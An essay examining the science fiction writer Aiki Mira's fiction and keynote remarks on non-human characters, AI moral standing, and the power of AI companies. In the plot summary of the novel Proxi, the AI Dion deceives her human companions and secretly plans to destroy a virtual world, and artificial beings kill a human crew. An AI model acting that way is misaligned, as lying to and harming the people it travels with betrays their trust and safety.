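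Haraway's idea of companion species is that humans and the beings they live with shape each other, so neither can be understood alone. *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003) is mostly about people and dogs, but Haraway also counted cyborgs, which are part organism and part machine, as companion species. A writer who accepts this can't treat the non-humans in a story as mere background, and has no reason to make an exception for machines.

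Mira takes the case against the conquering hero from Ursula K. Le Guin, the American science fiction writer. In *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction* (1986), Le Guin suggested that the first human tool was probably a container for carrying food home, not a weapon. A story can also work like a bag, holding many things together without following one man who kills something. If there is no hero at the centre, an AI or a bird can have part of the story.

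Mira's programme is Queer\*SF, set out in a manifesto on the website Tor Online in August 2022. The feminist science fiction of the 1960s and 1970s made more room for women, and Mira wants to do the same for queer people. Following the theorist José Esteban Muñoz, Mira argues that queer writing is already a kind of science fiction because it imagines ways of living beyond the here and now. Mira hopes science fiction readers will be open to it, since the genre has always dealt with strangers. In the headline of its interview with Mira on 5 April 2024, the newspaper *taz* called science fiction "the most important genre of our time".

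The programme also questions fixed categories of body and identity. In the novel *Neurobiest*, someone asks a young character called Soho which pronoun she uses. Soho replies that her generation has moved beyond such things, and when asked whether she means beyond gender, she says "beyond everything". If neither the body someone was born with nor a later alteration determines who they are, then having been built in a laboratory may not determine it either.

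### From character to moral standing

These ideas give a writer good reasons to let a machine have a story, but they don't show that anyone owes the machine anything. Proto, one of the active figures in Mira's novel *Proxi*, is a brightly coloured landscape of sand and melted plastic that spreads out of self-interest and wants to reach the next star. Proto can be as important to the plot as any person, but few readers would conclude that we have duties to it. So being a character is not enough for moral standing, and Mira doesn't say what else is needed.

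The usual answer is the capacity to suffer, which Peter Singer used in *Animal Liberation* (1975) to argue that the interests of animals count. By this standard, the bird has a claim, the plastic has none, and the AI has one only if it can feel. In a 2010 article on robot rights, Mark Coeckelbergh proposed instead that moral consideration comes from the relations between people and a robot, so we don't first have to find out what goes on inside it.

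Mira's talk of relationships and community is closer to Coeckelbergh's view. Mira cites him in the EuroCon keynote, but only for a 2026 paper on technology and authoritarian politics. His approach also has a drawback that matters for Mira's characters. A being with no relationships would have little claim on anyone, although it might need help the most, and a chatbot with millions of devoted users would have a strong claim even if it felt nothing.

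Mira comes closest to saying what standing non-human persons should have when describing the end of *Proxi* to Gebauer. The characters begin to build a kind of trans-species city in which "all human and non-human people" live together as citizens. Being a citizen is much more than having a story, because citizens have rights and a say in how others treat them. But Mira calls the city "a beautiful, wild idea" that made sense in a world where digital reality comes first, and doesn't suggest that real cities should adopt it.

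Judith and Christian Vogt, who also write science fiction, are more explicit in the essay that opens the AI feature in Wylutzki and Kettlitz' yearbook, and name self-awareness as a property that might matter. They think an AI able to solve problems in every field, as humans do, would probably be aware of itself, and that people would sooner or later have to discuss whether it was a person with rights.

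In the keynote, Mira instead offers an attitude called "impossible empathy", the ability to stay in relation with someone without fully understanding them. Mira's example is Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969), in which a visitor from Earth and a native of the planet Gethen become close although some of what each says is untranslatable. Kawi, one of the main characters in *Proxi*, has a similar experience with a bird. She realises that neither a description nor even living in an avatar will ever really give her the bird's point of view, and that she can only watch, listen and try to change her own.

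The philosopher Thomas Nagel made much the same point about bats in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). But Nagel assumed that there is something it is like to be a bat, as Kawi does with the bird. People disagree about whether there is something it is like to be a chatbot. Impossible empathy is good advice for dealing with a mind we can't understand, but it doesn't help us decide whether a chatbot has one. Mira's examples in the keynote are people, languages and the countries of Europe, and Mira doesn't extend the idea to machines.

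### Dion in *Proxi*

Equal dignity is harder to accept for a machine that lies, as the AI Dion does in *Proxi* (2024). According to S. Fischer, this was the third novel in a row to win Mira the KLP. Proxi is a virtual world where people live a second life. When a virus paralyses it, two users set off across a ruined Germany to find a hidden backup copy. On the way they pick up Dion, who has a synthetic human body and has escaped from a secret laboratory. Neither knows that Dion is responsible for the disaster and wants to destroy the copy as well.

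Dion's companions have a lot to lose. Tell is a refugee who works as a courier and becomes Monae, a famous singer, in Proxi. He can't get a permit for any other virtual world, so if he loses Proxi, he can no longer be Monae. Kawi, once a champion gamer, hasn't left her tower block in ten years and is thinking about suicide. Her only consolation is living in Proxi as a panther.

In the sample translation that S. Fischer offers to foreign publishers, part of the opening is told from Dion's point of view. It calls Dion "she", although her avatar is a huge man with a boxer's build. She works as a security guard at Monae's concerts and wears an electronic ankle tag. Other people visit Proxi by choice, but Dion is trapped there. Someone has shown her videos to make her understand why she should keep quiet about what she is. She knows that humans often torture AIs, but she doesn't understand why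 they torture each other.

So the place Tell and Kawi want to save was Dion's prison. This gives her a motive most readers can understand, but it doesn't justify her plan. She has already escaped by the time she joins the others, so destroying the copy won't make her any freer. It would stop people from torturing the bots in Proxi, though presumably by destroying the bots too.

Mira doesn't make Dion especially kind, either. When hunters hand her a caged panther that is probably a human player, she thinks it may or may not deserve its fate, and that this makes no difference to her. Then Monae sings, and Dion can't move. Monae orders her to open the cage, and Dion finds she knows the code. She begins to wonder whether she also knows the code for her own ankle tag. When the bird falls in a later scene, Dion catches it.

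Equal dignity also exposes Dion to blame. Tell and Kawi have every reason to feel betrayed by her, as nobody would by a computer virus, because she is a fellow traveller who has lied to them from the start. They need an apology from her, whereas if she were only a machine that had gone wrong, they would need a technician.

Readers have little reason to doubt Dion's moral standing, because Mira tells us that Dion feels a tug in her chest when Monae sings. A writer can decide that a fictional AI has feelings. With a real AI, we would have only its behaviour and its own reports to go on, and people would argue about both. Tego, the chip in Mira's first story, is closer to a real AI in this respect because readers see it only from outside.

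The three travellers reach an old oil rig with the server archive in a bunker below. A group of artificial beings like Dion has killed the human crew and started to connect the virtual worlds stored there. Dion, Tell and Kawi enter the copy of Proxi, but instead of destroying it they reconnect it to the network and weaken the borders between the worlds. Mira told Gebauer that some of this cooperation was a surprise. Mira had planned for several groups in the novel to prefer chaos and destruction to compromise, but they worked together in the end because groups that have to share a space learn to get along, although the killing of the crew suggests that this doesn't always happen in time.

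### Living with robots and chatbots

In the Oya conversation, Mira addresses existing AI most directly by asking when a relationship with a robot or chatbot helps a person and when it does harm. Mira says society should talk about such relationships openly and not reject them immediately. Mira adds that people will have to negotiate this again and again, and that with AI "we are only just beginning".

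Mira's question is about what is good for the human. Someone certain chatbots feel nothing could ask the same question, and it leaves open whether a robot could have a bad time in the relationship. Just before this, however, Mira asks whether several identities can live well together, and these may include artificial ones.

Mira says the stories are a place to try out such relationships, including ones that begin with prejudice or unequal power. In the novel *Neongrau*, for example, Wozniak hates robots and wants to know whether the café he is entering is a "robo joint". It turns out to be a walk-in vending machine, but he growls something racist and obscene anyway. Mira wants to leave room in the fiction for people who never give up such hostility, and tries to get close to them in writing, even when they might be unbearable in real life.

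For these negotiations to go well, Mira thinks people need dialogue and political structures in which they can make a difference. A relationship with a chatbot also involves a third party, the company that runs it and can change its behaviour or switch it off. Mira doesn't mention these companies when talking to Gebauer about relationships, but they dominate the July 2026 keynote.

### Language models, power and regulation

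In the keynote, Mira, who makes a living from language, is worried about it. Mira cites a working paper by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who estimated that more than half of the new books released on Amazon contain AI-generated text. Mira argues that language belongs to everyone who uses it, but that companies have taken what people wrote, trained models on it, and now sell it back to them. One example is that Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had the spines cut off millions of books so that it could scan the pages.

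Mira has little respect for the resulting prose, calling it correct but "undead", a language that "functions rather than thinks". Mira compares it to what Hannah Arendt called thoughtlessness. Arendt noticed that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, could explain himself only in stock phrases, and she saw this as a refusal to think.

The comparison with Eichmann doesn't quite work for the models themselves, because Arendt could blame him for making no effort to think when he was able to. A model that can't think isn't refusing to, and if it can think, Mira's description of its language is wrong. Mira's account of how models predict the next word doesn't settle whether they can think, since it describes the task and not everything a system may have to do to perform it well.

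The comparison makes more sense for people who let a model think for them, and Mira applies it to them too. Clichés spare us the trouble of thinking, and Mira says that language models now do this on an industrial scale. Some evidence supports Mira here. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reported in 2025 that ChatGPT made people's brainstormed ideas less diverse. It is harder to test whether novels will become more alike for the same reason.

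Mira wants to include non-human perspectives but is dismissive of the machines that can already hold a conversation, probably in part because language models have no bodies. Dion has one, as do most of the AIs in science fiction, according to the Vogts. Mira calls the body "our first medium of every utopia", an idea from Michel Foucault, and criticises technology billionaires who want to leave it behind for superintelligence and eternal life. But Mira isn't against virtual life as such, since the characters in *Proxi* feel freer to try out identities in the digital city than in the physical one.

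The risks Mira names are mostly about power. A few unaccountable people control the data, the AI and a growing share of politics, which Mira calls technofascism. Mira also mentions the water data centres use, the emissions they cause, and the "ghost workers", often in formerly colonised countries, who have to look at horrific material so that companies can remove it from the training data. Mira compares them to the child in Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", whose misery makes a whole city's happiness possible. In Mira's version, human workers, not the AI, suffer for our convenience. In the keynote, Mira doesn't discuss machine consciousness, rights for AI or the danger that AI systems might escape human control.

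Mira describes the European Union's AI Act as the world's first attempt to use AI more ethically and wants institutions to hold the companies accountable, but doesn't propose specific rules.

Mira doesn't want writers and artists to avoid the technology altogether. Mira imagines many small models in place of a few large ones. People would share them and take responsibility for them, and artists would train their own. Mira seems to have tried existing tools, because the picture of Proto in the Oya almanac is credited to "Aiki Mira with OpenArt", apparently the AI image generator of that name.
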